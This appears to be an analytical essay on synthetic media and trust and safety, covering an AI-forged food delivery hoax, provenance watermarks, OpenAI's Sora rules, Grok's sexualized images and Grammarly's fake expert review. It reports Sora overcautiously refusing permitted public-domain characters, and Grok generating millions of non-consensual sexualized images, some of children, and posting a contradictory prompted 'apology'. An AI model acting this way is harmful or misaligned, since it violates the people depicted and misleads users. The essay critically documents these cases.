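The 2024 elections were a poor test of another risk, persuasion by chatbots, which led OpenAI to ban campaign tools. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which talking with a language model changed people's opinions, for example by weakening their belief in conspiracy theories. But only 7 percent of people in a 2024 survey used generative AI for political news. Many more people use chatbots now, so chatbots could become more influential even if fake videos remain as unimportant as they were in 2024.

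### The food delivery hoax

On January 2, 2026, a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession from a supposed software engineer at an unnamed food delivery app. The engineer claimed that the company slowed standard orders to make priority ones look faster and gave each driver a "desperation score." Drivers who accepted every bad order supposedly scored high and stopped seeing the well-paid ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it drew more than 36 million views on X.

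In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Newton recounts that he was about to return from vacation and wanted a scoop. He sent the account his contact details on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and heard from the supposed whistleblower nine minutes later. The man's messages had frequent spelling mistakes, unlike the Reddit post. When Newton asked him to verify his identity, he sent a plausible-looking photo of an Uber Eats employee badge.

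The next morning he sent an 18-page paper titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling," with "Confidential" on every page. It was supposedly the work of an economics group at Uber, and its charts and formulas described the system behind the desperation score. Newton admits that it fooled him at first, because it resembled many AI papers he had read and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. But it backed up every other accusation in the Reddit post, including ones unrelated to the score, and it grew more lurid toward the end. Uber was supposedly exploring whether Apple Watch data could identify drivers in distress, and the paper proposed listening for crying through their phones.

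The man told Newton that other reporters had the paper too, and asked when he would publish. Newton asked for a current or former coworker who could help him understand it. "Not really," the man replied. Newton now suspected the badge, so he uploaded it to Google's Gemini chatbot and asked whether Gemini had made it. Gemini answered that Google AI had edited or generated "most or all" of the image. Newton then asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile. "Thats ok. Bye," the man wrote, and a few hours later he deleted his Signal account.

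Newton also showed the paper to a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who found mistakes in it. The engineer said that such companies run experiments and describe the results in narrowly focused documents, and that they do not write down sinister plans to exploit workers and evade regulators.

Harry Campbell, founder of the website The Rideshare Guy, knew that the post's claim about priority orders was false. He pointed out in Restaurant Business' *Dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes nerve* that customers who pay for priority get their food first when a driver is carrying several orders. Uber later confirmed that Uber Eats-branded badges do not exist, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*.

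### Watermarks, attached records and text detectors

Gemini could identify the badge because Google's image tools add a watermark called SynthID. After a model produces an image, a program called an encoder slightly changes the pixels in ways that people cannot see but a matching decoder can detect. *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains that the encoder can be used with any image generator because it works on finished images. Google has to decide how strong a signal counts as a positive result and when the decoder should give no answer.

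Newton notes that AI systems are notoriously unreliable at recognizing their own output, but the watermark check does not depend on that ability. When The Verge tested the badge, Gemini also mentioned misaligned words and odd coloring, but those were judgments from appearance and much weaker evidence than the watermark.

SynthID can show that someone used a Google tool on an image, but not that the image is false. A real employee might have used one to hide a name, although the "most or all" finding made that unlikely here. A negative result is much weaker evidence because the decoder finds only SynthID's own watermark, so a badge made with an image generator that doesn't add one would have gone undetected. Heavy editing can also damage a watermark.

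C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, relies instead on a record attached to the file. A camera or editing program adds data about where the file came from and how it has changed. A digital signature ties this record to the contents, so software can detect whether someone has altered either one. But a screenshot does not keep the record, and *SynthID-Image* notes that people often strip such data by accident and can easily remove it on purpose. Tools that do not support the standard never add a record. Many genuine photos therefore have none, so a missing record does not show whether an image is real or fake.

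Text is harder to check because a Reddit post has no pixels to mark, and copying and pasting removes any attached record. Developers can watermark text by nudging a model's choice of words, but rewriting weakens the signal. Most detectors look for statistical patterns common in AI writing, but people sometimes write that way too. According to Slashdot, The Verge ran the 586-word Reddit post through eight tools. Five rated it as likely AI-generated, two classed it as human, and ChatGPT's result was inconclusive. Even a perfect detector could not have shown whether the accusations were true. A Slashdot reader added that a real whistleblower might have an AI rewrite a post to disguise their style.

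### When a forgery costs nothing

Newton writes that for most of his career, the 18-page paper would have seemed highly credible, "in large part because it would have taken so ..." A document supports a source's story only if a real insider is more likely to provide it than a hoaxer is. To use invented numbers, if half of real insiders could supply such a paper but only one hoaxer in a hundred would bother to forge it, receiving the paper multiplies the odds that the source is real by 50. If AI lets half of hoaxers forge one in minutes, receiving the paper doesn't change the odds. Documents can therefore lose their value as evidence even if forgeries get no better, because forgeries become easier to make.

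Forged leaks predate AI. Newton recalls the fake documents about George W. Bush's military service that 60 Minutes used in 2004, and the phony emails that Russian military intelligence leaked along with real ones before France's 2017 election. AI lets people with far less at stake forge leaks too.

Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes Indicator, a newsletter about digital deception, told Newton that language models are "weapons of mass fabrication." Hoaxers can now send reporters fakes good enough to need checking, in quantities that were impossible before. Newton spent time on this hoax that he could have spent on real leads. Mantzarlis assumed it was a prank, but said that Russian influence operations also use false leads to waste the media's time.

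But the forged evidence does not explain the hoax's huge audience. Tony Xu, DoorDash's chief executive, denied the accusations on X on January 3, the day before Newton received the paper, according to Pringle (2026), in *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim that a major delivery app gives drivers*. People were sharing a short text that sounded true and that anyone could have written without AI. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* mentions real mistreatment of drivers, including misleading pay schemes that used tips to subsidize base pay. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that demand matters more than the cost of production. In Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026), Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean of DoorDash said the company would have responded the same way had it known the post was fake.

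The badge and the paper were meant for reporters, but they did not fool Newton. The SynthID check worked only because the hoaxer had used a Google tool, but Newton's other questions would have exposed him anyway, because he could not give a name or suggest a coworker. In 2019 Newton had interviewed a dozen people for each of his Facebook investigations, and that many consistent witnesses are much harder to fake than a PDF. Newton takes some comfort in old rules such as always getting a second source, though he is becoming more worried as AI improves.

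Those rules protect readers only when journalists follow them. Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets gave the accusations credibility before they were debunked. Stricter checks may also turn away real whistleblowers, since a frightened employee might be as unwilling as a hoaxer to give a name or involve a colleague.

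Hoaxes can also undermine real evidence. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* warns that believing such posts too readily weakens the documented case against delivery companies. Andrew Macdonald, an Uber executive, responded to the post by telling people not to trust everything they read on the internet. He was right about this post, but a company could say the same about a genuine leak.

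## Company rules for synthetic media

A watermark can identify a fake only after someone has made it. The company that runs the image generator can act earlier by refusing to make the picture. A social network rarely has that choice, because the posts it moderates already exist.

An AI company can also require a person's consent before its generator uses their face or voice, and it can limit risky features to adults or paying customers. Such a rule applies to every request at once, but the generator receives only the request, often before the user has decided what to do with the result. It lacks the context a moderator can see, such as who posted a photo, what the caption says and how the person in it responded.

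A company that runs both a generator and a feed needs rules for what users can make and for what the feed can show. For its video app Sora, OpenAI has general usage policies and a separate list of material it may remove from the feed, including criticism of people's appearance and dangerous challenges that children might copy. A user may therefore be able to make a video that OpenAI will not show to anyone else.

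### The decline of trust and safety

In 2023 Newton asked whether the industry had reached "peak trust and safety." Tech companies were laying off staff, and politicians were pressing platforms to stop removing misinformation about Covid and vaccines. He suggested that investment in content moderation might have peaked between Donald Trump's first election and the start of Joe Biden's presidency.

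Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (July 2025) describes Newton's visit to TrustCon, the annual conference of the field's professional association. Layoffs had continued at Meta, Google and Microsoft. Meta had rewritten its speech rules in ways that, in Newton's view, protected hate speech against women, immigrants and transgender people. X had dropped the vendor that helped it detect child sexual abuse material, and NBC had reported that hundreds of posts an hour were advertising such material on X.

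Newton complained that no leader in the field had objected publicly. He had waited more than six months for one of them to quit, write an op-ed or speak to a reporter on the record. He wrote that the silence looked "a lot like unilateral surrender." He feared that trust and safety would come to resemble human resources, a department that claims to help people but mostly protects the company from legal trouble. He partly blamed the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that makes platforms assess and reduce risks to their users. He saw clear benefits in the law, but thought it had helped turn an effort to promote human rights into "a dull compliance regime."

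Few of Newton's columns had drawn so many responses, and some were furious. He gave his critics most of the next edition, Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025). Several said executives had made these decisions and he was attacking subordinates who could not stop them. Others feared no other company would hire them, since the big platforms were all cutting back and had moved their policies in the same direction. Readers also recalled the harassment of Yoel Roth after he quit as Twitter's head of trust and safety. Chris Roberts, a leader in the field, argued that the work can succeed only behind the scenes.

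The replies were divided on compliance. Matheus Bevilacqua, who had worked at Uber and Zoom, agreed with Newton that companies now often ask for the minimum that will avoid a fine. A worker at a large platform answered that "the idealism you eulogize did not work" and that the European law raises the minimum standard without limiting how far companies can exceed it.

The letters came from readers who chose to write in, so they can't show how common each view is. But they weaken Newton's case, because someone fighting a policy inside a company looks as silent from outside as someone who has given up. The policy changes are firmer evidence of decline than the silence is. Newton also had a reporter's interest in insiders speaking up. His 2019 investigations had depended on moderators who broke nondisclosure agreements, and he put his Signal address in the TrustCon column.

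Newton had hoped the conference would discuss how to demand higher standards from employers, and he was disappointed to find panels on "more mundane, operational concerns." These included "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photos, and within six months X had a nudification crisis.

### OpenAI loosens its rules

AI companies were relaxing their rules in the same period. In February 2025, the standfirst of Platformer's *The chatbots are getting more adult* linked this to the decline of content moderation: "As content moderation falls out of favor, OpenAI says it will loosen up." The next month, OpenAI released a new image generator with fewer restrictions. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Willison, 2025) quotes a post explaining the change by Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior. Jang wrote that OpenAI was moving away from "blanket refusals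 in sensitive areas" and would concentrate on preventing real-world harm. She added that AI lab employees should not be the arbiters of what people may create.

The new approach lets users do more, but it is harder to apply than a blanket refusal because preventing harm requires guessing what someone will do with a picture, not just recognizing its subject. A lab's employees also still have to act as arbiters, since they decide which harms count.

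Platformer's *11 predictions for 2026* (2025) describes AI policy in 2025 as having become "both looser and more restrictive." OpenAI's rules for its video app moved in both directions within a month.

### Sora's first weeks

OpenAI released the Sora app on September 30, 2025, with a new video model, Sora 2. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), people could use the app to make and share clips of themselves and their friends. A user first recorded a short video of their face and voice. The app turned this into a "cameo," and the user decided who else could put it in a video. Social networks, by contrast, seldom get advance consent from the people in their users' photos.

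Copyrighted characters had weaker protection than people's likenesses, because Sora could use them unless their owners objected. Users quickly made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders "more granular control" in a statement that Tsai (2025) reproduces. The new rule would resemble the opt-in rule for people's likenesses, with some additional controls.

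The correction went too far. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that Sora was refusing to depict even public-domain characters, such as Steamboat Willie. It would not make a video of Dracula hanging out in Paris. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI acknowledged that "overmoderation is super frustrating" but wanted to be conservative while the world got used to the technology.

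On October 16 OpenAI and the family of Martin Luther King Jr. announced an agreement under which the company would prevent "disrespectful depictions" of him while it worked on better safeguards. On October 20 OpenAI announced another agreement, with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Fortune that this was "all well and good if you're famous." King's family and Cranston could get the company's attention, but most people who appear in fake videos have no union or agent to contact it for them.

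The standfirst of Platformer's *OpenAI’s chaotic Sora policies are a sign of the times* (2025) reads, "Principle-based content moderation is out. Chaos is in." "Chaos" fairly describes those three weeks, but the claim that principle-based moderation is out goes further than the events support. OpenAI started with the principle that living people should agree before they appear in a video. It extended that principle to characters and the dead only piecemeal, as powerful people complained.

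OpenAI has since decided to close Sora, for reasons that had little to do with these disputes. Tech Policy Press cites an estimate that generating the videos cost $15 million a day, and says that use fell by millions month after month. OpenAI had to pay for every clip, unlike a social network whose users supply its content for free. Altman had noticed in the first week that users were making many videos for very small audiences.

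### Grok's sexualized images

In early 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* noted in its subheading that researchers had predicted such harassment for years. X was then hosting images that users had uploaded, as social networks usually do, but two years later its own chatbot was generating such images.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, which xAI also owned. Anyone could reply to a photo on X and ask Grok to change it. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. Requests surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

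Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized pictures of women.

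The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group that Musk had once sued, estimated about three million sexualized images. Its count included men and children, and it classed any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexual. It found 101 sexualized images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, which implies more than 23,000 in total. Because the sample contained so few, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither method separates real people who had not consented from people who had or who were invented, so the totals don't show how many victims there were. Even so, the scale was new. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for this material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

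Moderators could hardly have reviewed every image Grok posted. Even if each had reviewed 400 posts a day, the most that Miguel did in Phoenix, X would have needed more than 1,200 of them. Changing which images Grok could generate was far more practical.

X's first official response, on January 3, was to warn users that it would remove illegal material and suspend the accounts of people who prompted Grok to make it, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Facebook could reasonably hold users responsible for what they posted, but here xAI's model had produced the image at a user's request. DiResta and Szóka argue in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (2026) that "free speech" rhetoric was obscuring any ethical responsibility for the harm.

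On January 8 X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which reduced the number of images considerably but meant that X now charged for the feature. On January 14 X barred the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users everywhere, paying or not. X and xAI also promised to block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal, according to Futurism (2026). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the same two-part policy, which left the wider ban dependent on local law. When Conger and colleagues checked about a week later, the account mostly refused requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

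Governments had responded in the meantime. A European Commission spokesman said, "This is not spicy. This is illegal" (Fortune, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok, amid a growing scandal over sexual deepfakes (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Malaysia, Britain, India and the United States opened investigations.

Platformer first covered the scandal in an item by Lindsey Choo, which ran below Newton's column on the food delivery hoax. Newton's own column on the scandal came about a week later. The standfirst of Platformer's *Grok gets blocked* credits "a handful of foreign governments" with doing what Apple, Google and the United States would not. Apple did, however, privately tell Grok's developers in January to fix the problem or lose their place in the App Store, according to Hart (2026), in *Grok's sexual deepfakes almost got it banned from Apple's App Store.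 Almost*. Grok stayed in the store, and Apple's customers heard nothing about the warning at the time, so the charge that Apple would not act in public still holds.

Some reporters made a smaller mistake by treating a remorseful message from Grok as an apology, although a user had prompted the chatbot to write it. Newton told User Mag that he had "some sympathy" for reporters who had asked the company for comment, been rebuffed and been left with only Grok's reply to print. But any user could get such a statement by asking, and Grok contradicted it in other replies, so it was not evidence of what xAI thought or planned to do.

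The Grok case supports the argument for regulation that an anonymous worker made to Newton the previous summer. X first blamed its users, and it adopted its strictest rule only after two countries blocked Grok and others threatened legal action. The timing doesn't show how much of the change was due to the governments and how much to Apple.

### Grammarly's "expert review"

A company can also use someone's reputation without copying their face. In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly introduced "expert review," which offered AI-written advice under the names of well-known writers. Grammarly's maker renamed itself Superhuman that October. The Verge found that the experts included Stephen King, the late astronomer Carl Sagan and several technology journalists, among them Newton, whose permission nobody had asked for.

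In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Newton describes signing up for a free trial and testing the feature on a colleague's draft about a protest. An imitation of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, suggested opening with "a chant echoing off glass towers or chalk dust in the air." Newton sent his friend Kara Swisher, another technology journalist, the advice attributed to her, and she called the company "rapacious information and identity thieves." An imitation of Newton never appeared in his tests. On a support page, Grammarly disclaimed any affiliation with the experts, but it displayed the advice beside their names.

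Superhuman told Newton that it would let experts opt out by email. That put the burden on people who might not know about the feature, and Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* (2026) pointed out that the dead could not opt out. On March 11, 2026, the investigative journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action in New York on behalf of people whose names the company had used, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). Superhuman withdrew the feature the same day.

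The subheading of Newton's follow-up attributes the withdrawal of Grammarly's Expert Review to Angwin's lawsuit and to "overdue reflections" by the chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra. But Mehrotra said in Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* that the company had announced the withdrawal before Angwin filed, and that few people had used the feature. Criticism had been building for days by then. SiliconANGLE's *Grammarly shuts down ‘Expert Review’ after pushback from the real experts* (2026) cites Newton's column as an example of that criticism, though The Verge had found the names first.

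Newton's column compares Grammarly with ordinary chatbots, which will edit anyone's draft "the way Casey Newton would" without asking or paying him. He considered Grammarly's conduct worse because the company had chosen the names and sold the result as a feature, but he found the distinction "narrower than I'd like it to be." His criticism also applies to Claude, made by his fiancé's employer, Anthropic. A ban on requests for a writer's style would be hard to defend, since people have always imitated writers they admire. A company can much more easily get permission before it puts a name on a product, as OpenAI did with faces in Sora.

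### Regulating design while protecting speech

Newton made a broader case for regulation in the spring of 2026, after juries found against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles and against Meta alone in New Mexico. The plaintiffs got around Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts, by arguing that design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications had caused harm.

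In Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, Newton agrees with part of the case against the verdicts. He objects to New Mexico's attack on encrypted messaging, and he opposes laws that restrict which legal content a platform may recommend, because a ban on posts about eating disorders could later expand to dissidents or LGBT people. But he denies that every design decision is editorial. YouTube's videos are the same whether or not they play automatically, and Snapchat messages read the same without "streaks" that reward users for writing every day.

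Newton concluded that harm at scale requires both content and design. He was responding to a thought experiment from Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt. Masnick argued that if every post on Instagram were a video of paint drying, nobody would become addicted, even with an endless feed. He took this to show that harm comes from content, and that a lawsuit about design is really a lawsuit about speech. Newton reversed the experiment by imagining an Instagram full of posts about self-harm and eating disorders, but with no autoplay or notifications and a button to press before each new post. He thought it obvious that fewer people would be harmed.

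Neither man offers data, and their experiments are compatible, since Masnick's shows that design is not enough to cause harm and Newton's shows that it could make the harm worse. The legal objection still stands, because if every injury involves some content, lawyers can describe almost any complaint about a post as a complaint about the feature that delivered it. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* warns that this would make Section 230 irrelevant without repealing it and would hurt small sites as well as Meta. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the First Amendment protects how platforms choose to deliver speech as well as the speech itself. The critics range from the libertarian Cato Institute to the progressive group Fight for the Future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*.

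Newton's distinction has some basis in law. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, says in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* that courts have separated what a book contains from how it was printed, although the boundary remains unsettled. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal, so higher courts may still reject the juries' approach. Newton's narrowest proposals, such as no notifications to teenagers after midnight, are the easiest to defend because they apply equally to every message.

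The distinction between design and content is harder to apply to a generator. Platformer asked in a standfirst whether the approach that beat Meta in New Mexico would work against ChatGPT. Newton's examples of design are features that a company can remove without changing the content. When X stopped Grok from putting real people in bikinis, it changed the content, because Grok no longer made those pictures. A law requiring the same restriction would need a different justification, such as the lack of consent from the person in the photo.
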